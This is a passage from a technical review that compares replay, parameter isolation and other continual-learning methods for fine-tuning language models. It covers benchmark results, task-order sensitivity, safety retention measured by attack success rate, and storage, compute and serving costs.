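Replay had the highest average score on TRACE for all five models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, although the benchmark's varied tasks should make it a harder test for replay. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.7 with full fine-tuning, 12.7 with a single adapter reused across tasks, and 55.5 with full fine-tuning and replay. Several of the same researchers also wrote the O-LoRA paper, in which replay performed poorly.

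The score of 12.7 is a poor measure of isolation, because reusing one adapter across tasks does not keep their parameters separate. It is also the lowest of the five adapter scores. With Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese-developed chat model, the reused adapter averaged 43.8, slightly higher than full fine-tuning. The replay run also had an advantage over ordinary replay, because its buffer included general instruction examples.

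The TRACE paper does include two isolation methods, but it trained them on a tenth of the data:

| Method, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Training examples per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Six worked examples in the prompt | none | 39.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 500 | 23.0 |
| O-LoRA | 500 | 41.3 |
| Progressive Prompts | 500 | 46.2 |
| Separate models | 500 | 57.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,000 | 48.7 |
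| Full fine-tuning with replay | 5,000 | 55.5 |

More data alone raised full fine-tuning by almost 26 points, so this table doesn't show that replay beats O-LoRA by 14. O-LoRA's result is still disappointing, because after training on all eight tasks it scored less than two points above the untrained model with six examples in its prompt.

Forgetting explains only part of the gap between O-LoRA and separate models. O-LoRA lost 6.2 points on earlier tasks, so it must have averaged about 47 just after learning each task, compared with 57.6 for separate models. As on the 15-task sequence, O-LoRA seems to lose more by learning too little than by forgetting, although the separate models probably trained all their weights and had more capacity.

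### Comparisons on current models

With Llama-3.1-8B, O-LoRA's advantage over a reused adapter almost disappears. In the GeRe experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained O-LoRA on the 15-task sequence with the same adapter settings as their other LoRA runs:

| Method | Average over 15 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One reused adapter | 73.4 | 55.8 |
| O-LoRA | 73.7 | 55.9 |
| One adapter with general-text replay | 75.5 | 58.7 |
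| Multi-task training | 80.3 | |

With T5, O-LoRA had scored about 60 points higher than the reused adapter. Here the reused adapter was already within seven points of multi-task training, so there was much less forgetting for the penalty to prevent. These runs used a larger model than the T5 runs, a learning rate one tenth as high, and more data for most tasks. It's not clear which of these changes reduced the forgetting.

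Replay scored about two points higher in this comparison, but it used public text instead of old task examples. Zhang and colleagues note that the original O-LoRA paper reported that O-LoRA beat ordinary replay, and they present their own result as going further. Their experiment didn't include ordinary replay, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of replay compare.

Hazard and colleagues provide an indirect comparison of replay with hard isolation on the same model. Training a separate model for each task averaged 72.6 on the 15-task sequence, which is roughly what isolated adapters would score if a router always chose the right one. The best version of replay averaged 68.5. On the short benchmark, the separate models scored 75.3 and the best version of replay scored 76.0. Isolation could therefore score up to four points higher than replay on the longer sequence, but a router that often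 chose the wrong adapter could easily eliminate that advantage.

#### Streams of up to 100 tasks

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMem*, tested much longer sequences, with up to 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. UniMem leaves the language model frozen and stores each task in its own memory block, a small set of trained vectors that the attention layers can read. For each request:

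1. A router compares the request with a trained token for each known task, and with one more token that stands for "new".
2. If a known task is a confident match, the model uses that task's memory block.
3. Otherwise, UniMem stores the request in a buffer and adds similar stored examples to the prompt.
4. When the buffer is full, UniMem groups similar requests and trains a new memory block for each group that is consistent enough.

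The replay baseline trains one LoRA adapter and mixes 10% of the earlier samples into each new block of training. The table gives UniMem's lead in percentage points, counting only answers that match the reference exactly:

| Model | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +13.2 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +2.8 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.4 | +2.2 | −0.5 |

UniMem wins in eight of the nine cases, but its lead doesn't grow with the number of tasks. On Qwen3-8B, where the results most favor replay, a single adapter with 10% replay was still competitive with UniMem after 100 tasks. This suggests that many tasks don't inevitably overwhelm a shared adapter.

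Part of UniMem's lead over replay comes from step 3, which adds retrieved examples to the prompt, something the replay baseline doesn't do. Without retrieval, UniMem's score at 50 tasks drops from 47.2 to 46.5 on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 51.8 to 50.9 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its lead shrinks to 0.7 and 1.1 points.

In another experiment, Xia and colleagues measured the effect of separate memory on its own. Using LLaMA-3.1-8B, they compared a memory block for each task with one block shared by all tasks. Separate blocks scored 1.2 points higher with 10 tasks and 2.7 points higher with 50. This suggests that interference grows with the number of tasks, and that replay offset much of it in the main comparison.

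UniMem beat the replay adapter on a mixed stream of six language-understanding tasks from SuperGLUE, by 9.0 points with a 1-billion-parameter model and 8.5 points with a 3-billion-parameter one. Some of the test sets are tiny. CB, on which UniMem led by 18 and 12.5 points, has 56 test examples in the GeRe paper's version. If this comparison used the same version, one answer would be worth 1.8 points.

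#### Rescaling weights instead of adding to them

GAIN, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, introduced, is neither replay nor isolation. It multiplies existing weights by trained factors:

W_new = S·W

where S is a diagonal matrix. All domains share the same factors, and no old data are needed. Yao and colleagues trained models on eight kinds of text in sequence and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They report that a larger version of GAIN preserved earlier domains as well as a LoRA adapter with replay did. It also beat PackNet-LoRA, an isolation method that reserves part of an adapter for each domain, by 17 percentage points.

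Together, these two results imply that replay also did much better than PackNet-LoRA. They don't imply that replay is unnecessary for instruction tuning, because perplexity on medical or financial text is weak evidence of whether a model can still produce the right label for an old task.

GAIN also learns less than LoRA. On GPT-2 Large, its basic version lowered perplexity on each new domain by an average of 10.8%, while LoRA without replay at the same learning rate lowered it by 21.4%. After all eight domains, GAIN had kept nearly all of its improvement, whereas LoRA's perplexity was on average 13% higher than before training. A developer who needs large changes in behaviour might still prefer LoRA with replay.

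Yao and colleagues attribute GAIN's stability to its use of multiplication, which keeps outputs within the directions the original matrix can already produce. This explanation is doubtful for the attention output matrix, which is square. If a square matrix has full rank, it can already produce every direction, so LoRA can't add a new one either. The small size of GAIN's changes is a simpler explanation, since 98.7% of its factors stayed within 5% of 1.

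### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Most of these papers introduce a method that performs best on average in the paper's own tests. The results can still be correct, but this makes the test conditions important. A fair test of replay against isolation would control at least four things.

Replay stores examples from each task, and parameter isolation stores weights. A rank-8 adapter on T5-large's query and value matrices has about 2.4 million parameters, which take up 4.7 megabytes at 16 bits each. The same space would hold about 4,700 one-kilobyte examples, while each task in the 15-task sequence has only 1,000. With equal storage, replay could therefore keep all the old data. None of the main comparisons gives replay that much, although Zhao and colleagues' test with 100% replay comes close.

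Replay normally adds old examples to the new ones, so the model trains on more text than it would with isolation. GeRe replays 1,000 general texts, four times the number of training examples in its smallest task. A fair test could give the isolation method extra passes through the new data, or make each old example replace a new one. It should also count the training of any auxiliary model, such as SAPT's generator, which trains for 5,000 steps of 16 inputs on each task, equivalent to 80 passes through the task's 1,000 examples.

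A comparison should specify which methods get task labels or task boundaries, and when. In the SuRe paper, Progressive Prompts scores 78.4 with task labels available at test time, while SuRe needs task boundaries only during training.

Studies differ in how they tune the methods they compare. For one order of the 15-task sequence, Wang and colleagues list a value for each of O-LoRA's two penalties on every task, 30 in all, although the second penalty doesn't appear in the paper's objective. They list no settings specific to replay. Zhao and colleagues started from each baseline's published settings and searched for a better learning rate and batch size if the baseline fell short of its expected performance. This is fairer, but it gives the most help to methods with a known score to reach.

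Among the text studies, Zhao and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They used the same model and task orders for every method, gave none of them labels at test time, retuned weak baselines and tried several amounts of replay. For T5, their results suggest that 2% replay is roughly equal to O-LoRA on classification and clearly better on varied tasks, while separate modules with a reliable way to choose among them can beat both. However, they did not match training compute across methods, and their results provide little evidence about larger models, where the reused adapter in GeRe hardly needed protection.

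*CL-VISTA*, the video benchmark by Guo and colleagues, has the best design in some respects. It reruns ten methods in one code base, including replay, O-LoRA and the separate adapters of MR-LoRA. It also measures training time, inference time and storage, and it uses a language model to judge the answers so that a change in format doesn't count as forgetting. No method was best on every measure. Those that prevented forgetting tended to do worse on general video understanding or to need much more time or storage.

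Guo and colleagues also found that a modern model with one reused adapter barely forgot anything on two older video benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't distinguish a good method from an ineffective one, even with equal budgets. Researchers comparing methods on text should first run the reused adapter alone to check for the same problem.

Even in *CL-VISTA*, the storage measure counts only model weights, so every extra adapter worsens isolation's storage score, but a replay buffer full of videos would not affect replay's.

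## How results change with task order

Most scores in the previous sections are averages over two or three task orders, which can hide large differences between orders. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of T5-large's weights on the four tasks of the short benchmark, final accuracy was 18.9% in one order and 41.7% in another.

Task order can matter in three ways. The first is recency. No later training has caused the model to forget the last task, and the amount of forgetting measured on the earlier tasks depends on which task came last. If the science questions in TRACE had come last, for example, Vicuna-13B's temporary drop to zero on the monetary-policy task could have lowered its final average over eight tasks by about nine points.

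Neighbouring tasks also affect each other. When two tasks have similar inputs, what the model learns from one can help with the other if they need similar answers. If the answers conflict, training on the second task overwrites what the model learned from the first, as when it has to sort support tickets in one task and summarise them in the next.

Each task starts from the weights produced by training on earlier tasks. Order can affect results because task A may be good preparation for task B even if B is poor preparation for A.

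### The best order in a linear model

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, calculated the effect of order in a model simple enough to solve. In each task i, hidden variables s produce both the input x and the target y:

x = A_i s and y = B_i s

The learner is a single matrix W that predicts y from x, without replay or isolation. It trains on one task until the error stops falling, then moves to the next. Tasks have similar inputs if their A matrices are correlated, and similar targets if their B matrices are. When there are many more input dimensions than hidden variables, the average total error after the last task is

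E = ‖C_out^(1/2) (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in)‖²

The matrix C_in holds the input correlations between every pair of tasks, and C_out holds the target correlations. Task order matters because U, the part of C_in above the diagonal, depends on which task of each pair came first.

With two tasks, input correlation ρ and identical B matrices, the formula reduces to ρ²(1 − ρ)². The error is zero if the inputs are unrelated or identical, and largest at ρ = 0.5. If the targets are unrelated, the error is ρ²(1 + ρ²), which grows with input similarity. At ρ = 1 it reaches 2, twice the error on the first task before any training.

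Two tasks give the same total in either order, but three don't. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and C also 0.5, and A and C only 0.25, with identical targets. The formula then gives:

| Order | Total error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 |

The other three orders are mirror images of these. The best order starts with the two tasks that differ most and ends with B, which resembles both.

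This example fits the two rules that Li and Hiratani derived. The "periphery-to-core" rule puts the least typical task first and the most typical last, and the "max-path" rule makes consecutive tasks as dissimilar as possible. In a chain of five tasks, the worst order had about seven times the error of the best, and following the chain from A to E was among the worst orders.

Li and Hiratani derived the rules by giving every pair of tasks the same correlation and then changing those correlations slightly. With seven tasks and a correlation of 0.3, making the first two tasks more alike raised the total error, while making the first and last more alike lowered it. A final task that resembles the first can presumably restore some of what the model has forgotten about the first.

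The rules apply only when tasks are positively correlated on average, and the periphery-to-core order didn't reliably beat a random one when that correlation was weak. The max-path rule also needs enough tasks. The theory assumes randomly generated tasks, one visit to each task and training to convergence, whereas many language-model studies make a single pass through 1,000 examples. To follow the rules, developers must also know all the tasks in advance, though those who know only some could still postpone an awkward task.

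Li and Hiratani tested both rules on image classifiers, estimating the similarity of two tasks by training on one and testing on the other. On average, each rule did better than both its opposite and random ordering. Li and Hiratani left language models to future work.

### Similar or dissimilar neighbours?

The max-path rule had already appeared in experiments. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, expected the shortest path through a set of tasks to cause the least forgetting, but the longest path did. They measured the distance from an old task to a new one as

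c = gᵀHg

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and H describes how the old task's loss curves. At the end of the old task's training its own gradient is near zero, so a small step on the new task raises the old loss roughly in proportion to c. The longest path therefore takes the steps that look most harmful one at a time. It still had 3.5 to 10.5 points less forgetting than the shortest path on four sets of image tasks. Against a random order, however, its advantage was statistically significant on only one of the four.

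By contrast, Nikandrou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually*, trained a visual question answering model on one task and then another. The model forgot less of the first task when the two tasks had more similar answers. After training on counting questions, which have few possible answers, it lost between 78% and nearly 100% of its accuracy on each of the other question types.

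The two results measure different things, since one concerns a single step and the other the state after a whole sequence. The linear model also leaves out a kind of damage that matters for language, because it assumes that tasks with unrelated inputs don't interfere at all. In one example from Nikandrou and colleagues, a model asked what kind of bird was in a picture answered "one" after training on other question types. It had carried an answer format over to an unrelated question, much as language models do in spurious forgetting. For instruction tuning, it may therefore be riskier to end with a task that has a narrow set of labels than to train on two similar tasks in a row. None of the text studies covered here tests this directly.

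### The spread in published results

The papers behind the main comparisons number their short-benchmark orders 1 to 3 and their 15-task orders 4 to 6. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across each set of three:

| Method, all with T5-large | Short benchmark | Spread | 15 tasks | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequential fine-tuning | 18.9–41.7 | 22.8 | 7.4–7.5 | 0.1 |
| Replay | 55.2–61.3 | 6.1 | 53.1–55.0 | 1.9 |
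| LFPT5 (generated replay) | 67.6–77.9 | 10.3 | 68.2–70.4 | 2.2 |
| New adapters, no penalty | 64.9–68.3 | 3.4 | 58.5–63.3 | 4.8 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4–76.3 | 0.9 | 64.8–72.3 | 7.5 |
| Progressive Prompts | 75.0–75.2 | 0.2 | 77.7–78.0 | 0.3 |
| Reservoir replay (SuRe paper) | 76.5–77.7 | 1.2 | 68.3–69.6 | 1.3 |
| SuRe with slow adapter | 76.9–78.8 | 1.9 | 74.8–75.6 | 0.8 |

The first six rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last two from Hazard and colleagues.

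A method can have a small spread because it does badly in every order, as full fine-tuning does on 15 tasks, where it varies by only 0.1 points. Its average of 7.4 is a total of 111 points over the 15 tasks, about what a model would get from doing well on the last task and little else. On the short benchmark, recency can't explain the whole range. A perfect score on the last of four tasks adds only 25 points to the average, so the model that reached 41.7 must have kept a good deal from the other three.

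The 0.3-point spread for Progressive Prompts is doubtful too, because the three scores match results from a different model and benchmark. Hazard and colleagues instead list scores from 77.8 to 78.8, which is still a narrow range.

Replay's scores vary more with task order than O-LoRA's on the four-task benchmark but less on the fifteen-task benchmark, so neither method is steadier in general. Almost all of O-LoRA's spread on the fifteen-task benchmark comes from order 5, where it scores 64.8, compared with 72.3 and 71.6 in the other two orders. Order 5 is also the worst for N-LoRA and OLieRA, by about three points, so O-LoRA's low score probably isn't an accident of one run.

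Task order affects comparisons between papers. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced SAPT, tested only orders 4 and 6 and reported 69.2 for O-LoRA. The original O-LoRA scores on those two orders average 72.0, nearly three points higher. The gap looks much smaller against the original overall average of 69.6, which includes other orders.

### Which methods should depend on order

Task order should have no effect if a developer trains each module separately, starting from the original model, and selects it by a correct task label. Each module then depends only on its own task's data and the random seed, which is why the tables show identical scores for separate models in every order. Adding a learned router can make results depend on order again, because later tasks may change which modules it selects.

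Even with perfect labels, task order can change how well Progressive Prompts learns a task, because each new prompt trains alongside the earlier ones. For example, the Yelp prompt can draw on the Amazon prompt only if Amazon came first. Order can't affect forgetting, because old prompts never change.

Task order can affect O-LoRA's results in more ways. The first adapter can use any output directions, while later ones are penalized for overlapping with it. By the end of a 15-task sequence, the first task's inputs also pass through 14 adapters added after the model learned that task, whereas no adapters are added after the last task.

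The published scores suggest that summing the adapters creates some of the dependence on order and that the penalty adds to it. Even without the penalty, new adapters do worst in order 5, at 58.5. Adding the penalty gains 9.0 points in order 4 and 9.9 in order 6, but only 6.3 in order 5. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty weights for each long order, so their figures may understate the spread that a developer would see with fixed settings.

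Adaptation-aware probing depends only partly on task order. Han and colleagues choose each task's core weights from trial runs that all start from the original model, so the order doesn't affect the choice. It still affects training, because tasks can share core weights and each task starts from the model as the earlier ones left it.

Replay should reduce the effect of task order as its share of training grows. If the model replays all the old data, its last training stage uses the same examples in every order, and only the starting weights differ. With a small buffer, a task's position still affects how much it is replayed. In a sequence of 15 tasks with 1,000 examples each, a replay ratio of 1:2 adds 500 old examples to each task after the first. If these are divided equally among the old tasks, the model replays about 1,600 examples of the first task in total, 36 of the fourteenth and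 none of the last.

### Why three orders can't establish a ranking

Fifteen tasks have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, but the three in common use aren't very different from one another. Orders 5 and 6 share an identical run of nine tasks, from MNLI to AG News. In all three orders, Amazon comes immediately after Yelp and CB immediately after MNLI, and these are the most obviously related pairs. The results therefore can't show what happens when similar tasks are far apart, as the max-path rule recommends. On the short benchmark, Amazon, the only sentiment task, is second in every order.

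In Hazard and colleagues' table, reservoir replay beats O-LoRA by 0.3 points on average, but only because of order 5, where it leads by 3.9 points. O-LoRA leads by 0.4 points in order 4 and by 2.2 in order 6. Even if the three orders were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about −7 to +8 points.

The ranking of the orders is also unstable. In one of Wang and colleagues' tables, O-LoRA with T5-base scores highest in order 2, at 75.8. In another table, which varies the adapter's rank, order 2 gives the lowest score at all four ranks, between 71.1 and 73.4. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so either small changes in settings can reverse the effect of order or random variation is about as large as the effect.

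The gap between the best and worst result grows with the number of task orders tested, so it isn't directly comparable between studies that test different numbers of orders. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap averages 1.7 standard deviations for three orders and 5 for a hundred. The standard deviation is a fairer measure, although three orders give only a rough estimate of it.

### Replay and order in visual question answering

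The question-answering study offers better evidence that replay reduces the effect of order, because it reports standard deviations over five random orders. In the hardest setting, each task was a different type of question, and the model had already trained on images and text:

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.8 | 5.6 |
| EWC (penalty on changing important weights) | 66.8 | 3.5 |
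| Replay, 500 examples per old task | 69.2 | 0.4 |

Accuracy after plain fine-tuning varied by more than 15% depending on task order, and with EWC it still varied by about 10%. Replay almost eliminated the variation, even for a model without pre-training, where it reduced the standard deviation from 8.8 to 0.3.

Two task orders can produce models with the same average score that fail on different questions. When the tasks were groups of objects, such as animals or food, the overall score of plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across orders, but on questions beginning "What sport" the standard deviation was 14.1 points. Replay reduced it to 0.7 on those questions.

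Replay doesn't always have this effect. Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, tested all 120 orders of five tasks from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. Plain replay with a buffer of 50 examples averaged 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.8. The tiny buffer is a likely reason for the difference from the other study, though the models and tasks also differ.

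### Methods that reduce the effect of order

Nag and colleagues' own method, HTCL, collects tasks into small groups and tries every order within each group. Ten tasks in groups of three, three and four need 6 + 6 + 24 = 36 trials, compared with 3.6 million for every possible order. HTCL keeps the best model from each group and merges it into a long-term model:

w ← w + (H + λI)⁻¹ [λ(w_group − w) − g]

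Here w is the long-term model's weights and w_group is the weights of the group's best model. The gradient g and curvature H of the loss on the tasks so far come from replayed examples and the current group's data, and λ sets how strongly w is pulled towards w_group. If g is zero, a weight with no curvature moves all the way to its value in w_group, while one with a curvature of 9λ moves only a tenth of the way. HTCL moves the second weight less because the old tasks depend heavily on it.

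On 20 Newsgroups, adding HTCL to a stronger replay method raised average accuracy from 58.2% to 64.5% and lowered the standard deviation from 8.4 to 5.6, but much of the dependence on order remained. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the standard deviation fell by more, from 5.6 to 1.8, but training took about four times as long.

HTCL also needs the data for a whole group of tasks at once. A developer who has that data could train on the group jointly, leaving no task order within it to search over. Nag and colleagues don't include this simpler option in their main comparisons, so it isn't clear how much trying different orders contributes to HTCL's results. They tested HTCL only on classification, not instruction tuning.

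### Safety under different orders

Order could also affect whether a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. After each stage, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is better:

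| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Bach and colleagues' own method, gradient-based selection, trains on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. It leaves out examples with very large gradients, which damaged safety most in their tests. Many of these were short-answer questions, whose expected answers are much terser than the model's usual style.

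Bach and colleagues report that their method's gains hold across task orderings, which is evidence about the method but doesn't identify a safe order. The table's averages would also depend on order even if the final model didn't. Suppose one of four tasks raises the attack success rate from 5% to 40% and the others leave it unchanged. The average over the four stages is 40% if that task comes first and about 14% if it comes last, although the final model is equally unsafe. The variation between stages was large. For O-LoRA on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 28 points, more than the average.

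The same experiments suggest that reducing the harm tasks do to each other would also make order matter less. On Qwen3-4B, training on medical questions lowered the mathematics score by 32.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.5 with gradient-based selection. With the smaller loss, it should matter much less whether mathematics comes before or after medicine.

### What a sound test of order would report

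Bell and Lawrence's experiments are a good example of how to test the effect of task order. They trained on each set of tasks three times: once as a baseline, once in the same order with a new random seed, and once in a different order. Changing the order altered the results significantly more than changing the seed. They also used pilot runs to calculate how many task sets they needed, then discarded the pilot data.

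For the short instruction-tuning benchmark, researchers could test all 24 task orders. For 15 tasks, they would have to draw orders at random and run every method on the same ones, with more than one seed per order. Testing 20 orders instead of three would shrink the 95% margin of error from about 8 points to 1.5, if the difference between replay and O-LoRA varied as much as it does in Hazard and colleagues' table. The 15-task sequence is short enough for this to be practical with T5.

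The settings should stay the same across orders, because a developer can't tune a penalty for a sequence that hasn't happened yet. A paper should report the score for every order, the standard deviation and the worst case, along with each task's score when the model first learned it and at the end. Comparing those two task scores would help distinguish an order that causes forgetting from one that makes later tasks harder to learn. For safety, a paper should report the final attack success rate next to any average over stages.

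## Storage, computing and data-retention costs

For text, a small replay buffer usually takes up less space than the adapters that would replace it, although some papers present avoiding a store of old examples as a way to save memory. Parameter isolation is more likely to reduce training computation and make deletion easier, but it can make the finished model harder to serve.

### A storage example on TRACE

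If a developer keeps 1% of each TRACE task, the buffer holds 50 examples per task. The average input lengths that Chen and colleagues list for the eight tasks add up to 5,662 tokens, so the buffer contains about 283,000 input tokens. At four bytes per token, these take up 1.1 MB, 63% of which is meeting transcripts. The answers would add a little more.

In a 32-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096, a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices has 4.2 million parameters, which take up 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. Adapters for eight tasks take up 67 MB, about 59 times the size of the buffer.

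| Stored for eight tasks | Size |
|---|---|
| 1% of the training inputs | 1.1 MB |
| 10% of the training inputs | 11 MB |
| 20% of the training inputs | 23 MB |
| Eight rank-8 adapters | 67 MB |
| All the training inputs | 113 MB |

Even 20% replay, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues recommend for mathematics and code, would take a third as much space as the adapters. In this example, isolation saves storage only if the developer would otherwise keep more than about 60% of the old inputs.

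Replay has to store trained weights as well. If it trains one rank-8 adapter, the total is 9.5 MB, a seventh of what isolation needs. But a single adapter for eight tasks may need a higher rank. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave O-LoRA a rank-32 adapter for each TRACE task and gave replay one shared rank-256 adapter. Eight rank-32 adapters have as many parameters as one rank-256 adapter, so the two methods stored about the same number of weights after eight tasks. O-LoRA would need more from the ninth task onwards.

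In that comparison, on Gemma-2 9B, O-LoRA also scored higher than 10% replay, at 62.7 against 54.2. About seven points of the gap came from learning the tasks better initially, and the rest from forgetting less. These gains may justify the extra storage that isolation needs in longer sequences, though the comparison covers only one model and one task order.

### Where the comparison reverses

One rank-8 adapter takes up as much space as about 2.1 million stored tokens. That space would hold 54,000 questions from the shorter arithmetic task, which has only 5,000, but just 590 meeting transcripts. A replay buffer with more than 12% of the meeting transcripts would therefore be larger than the adapter for that task. A buffer of 500 KB photographs would be larger after 17 images.

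Replay takes far more storage when it saves the model's activations. Ning and colleagues' own method keeps 200 training sequences per task, along with one layer's activations at every token. For Gemma-2 9B, that means 3,584 16-bit numbers per token, or about 7 KB, compared with four bytes for the token ID. The total is 1.4 GB per task, roughly six times the size of one of their O-LoRA adapters at the same precision.

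Isolated modules can also be much smaller than a LoRA adapter. UniMem, the method that Xia and colleagues tested on up to 100 tasks, adds 60,444 parameters per task to a 3-billion-parameter model, or 121 KB at 16 bits. Eight such modules would take 0.97 MB, slightly less than the 1% buffer.

UniMem doesn't always add a module for a new task. In one run with 100 new tasks, it created 76 modules, merged several similar tasks into existing ones and left ten rare tasks in its buffer of past requests. The buffer can hold 1,600 requests before UniMem searches it for new tasks, so UniMem still has to store text even though its modules are small.

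Replacing a buffer with a generator can increase storage. Zhao and colleagues say that generated inputs avoid the burden of maintaining a fixed memory of real examples. But if SAPT's generator for each task is a rank-8 adapter on T5-large, it takes 4.7 MB, while 20 real inputs of one kilobyte each would take 20 KB. Avoiding real examples may still be worthwhile for privacy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that computing and storage requirements would become large with hundreds of tasks.

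"Memory" can also mean the GPU memory needed for training. The common Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every trained weight. At 32 bits each, these take about 54 GB when training all the weights of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, but only about 34 MB when training just the rank-8 LoRA adapter. The saving comes from LoRA rather than isolation, so a developer can get the same benefit by using replay with an adapter.

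### How replay adds to training

Suppose there are N tasks of equal size and each stage replays a fraction r of every earlier task. Stage i then trains on 1 + r(i − 1) tasks' worth of data. Over the whole sequence, the total is

N + r(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = N + rN(N − 1)/2

Dividing the extra work by N gives an overhead of r(N − 1)/2. With a fixed replay ratio, each stage after the first adds the same amount of old data, so the overhead hardly changes as the sequence grows:

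| Replay | Extra training, 8 tasks | Extra training, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of each earlier task | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% of each earlier task | 35% | 495% |
| One old example for every four new | 22% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues used 32 GPU-hours to train one model on all eight TRACE tasks. At that scale, replaying 1% of every old dataset would add about one GPU-hour, and replaying 10% would add about 11. Neither increase is likely to decide which method a developer chooses. With 100 tasks, replaying 10% of every old dataset would make training take almost six times as much compute, and the developer would probably have to cap the total amount of replayed data.

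The formula assumes that examples have similar lengths. In TRACE, the seventh task has about 195,000 input tokens, while 1% of the six earlier tasks has about 244,000, mostly from meeting transcripts. Replay more than doubles the input for that stage, although it adds only about 4% over the whole sequence. (Chen and colleagues drop prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, which would reduce both figures.)

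Replay can also leave training time unchanged if old examples replace new ones. Xia and colleagues' replay baseline swaps 10% of each new block of training data for old examples, so the number of examples stays the same. But it draws the old examples from a pool of all earlier training data, so a developer has to store all of that data.

### Extra passes through the data

Selecting or generating replay examples can take more compute than training on them. SuRe, from Hazard and colleagues, scores each new dataset in an extra forward pass. A full training pass takes roughly three times the compute of a forward pass, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward one. With LoRA the ratio is closer to two, since most weights need no gradients. Scoring therefore takes between a third and a half of the compute of one training pass.

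Hazard and colleagues train for only one pass, so scoring could add as much computation as a replay ratio of 1:2. With five passes per task, it would add 7–10%. A developer could probably avoid most of this extra computation by recording each example's loss during ordinary training, although the scores would then come from different stages of the model's learning.

The cost of On-Policy Replay grows differently, because the model answers every earlier prompt again after each task. Over the eight TRACE tasks, that makes

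5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 140,000 answers

At a 1% budget, the method then trains on only 350 of them. With 100 tasks of the same size, the total would be almost 25 million answers, regardless of the buffer's size.

Chen and colleagues state that training dominates the cost in their experiments, and a rough calculation supports this. They train for three to seven passes per task, so just reading the old prompts would take about a fifth as much computation as training. Generating the answers, each up to 512 tokens long, would take more. Answering only a random sample of the old prompts would be the obvious way to limit the cost for a long sequence of tasks.

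Isolation avoids these passes through old data, but it still adds some training time. Wang and colleagues claim that O-LoRA adds no training overhead, but Ning and colleagues measured 1.78 seconds per step for O-LoRA and 1.70 for unprotected training, about 5% more. Their replay method, which compares stored activations with new ones, took 2.26 seconds. The O-LoRA test used only two tasks and smaller adapters than the other runs, so it doesn't show how training time grows over a long sequence of tasks. O-LoRA's penalty compares the new adapter with every earlier one, but each comparison takes very little computation relative to running the model.

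*MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ten biomedical datasets in eight random orders, reports that replay and methods that constrain training updates give strong retention but may need substantially more GPU-hours.

### Serving one model or many modules

A replay-trained model is the simplest to serve because it has one set of weights, and its size and speed stay the same however many tasks it learns. O-LoRA offers the same advantages if the developer merges its adapters into the original weights.

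Without merging, 100 rank-8 adapters would take 839 MB of storage, far less than 100 full models of 13.5 GB each. Keeping all the adapters active would add about 6% to the computation for each token. The rank-32 adapters in Ning and colleagues' experiments are larger, at 225 MB each, so 100 tasks would need 22.5 GB, more than the 9-billion-parameter model itself.

A router that chooses one adapter per request avoids most of the extra computation, but it may add delay. Routers that average token embeddings add very little. Routers that use the model's final hidden state, such as UniMem's, must first run the request through the network. UniMem keeps its task modules inactive while it chooses one, so it probably has to process the request twice. This would nearly double the time needed to process a long transcript, but not the time needed to generate the answer. Xia and colleagues don't report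 the delay.

Separate modules also complicate batching. A server usually processes many requests together so that it reads the large weight matrices from memory only once per batch. A single merged model can do this for any mixture of tasks. With separate adapters, the server can still compute Wx for the whole batch, then add A_iB_ix for each group of requests that uses adapter i. If the developer merges each adapter into its own copy of W, requests for different tasks can't share the main computation.

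SAPT's blending makes this harder, because two requests from the same task can need different mixtures of adapters. If the server builds a separate rank-8 blend for each of 64 requests, the blends alone take 537 MB. Picking one adapter would make serving easier but would lose the accuracy that blending adds.

### Merging makes deletion harder

Suppose a customer's contract ends and the developer has to remove everything learned from that customer's support tickets. If the tickets had their own adapter, trained from the original model, the developer can delete that adapter and any router data for the task. This doesn't affect the other adapters, which don't depend on it. If the router shares statistics across tasks, as EPI does with its covariance matrix, the developer would also need to recalculate those statistics.

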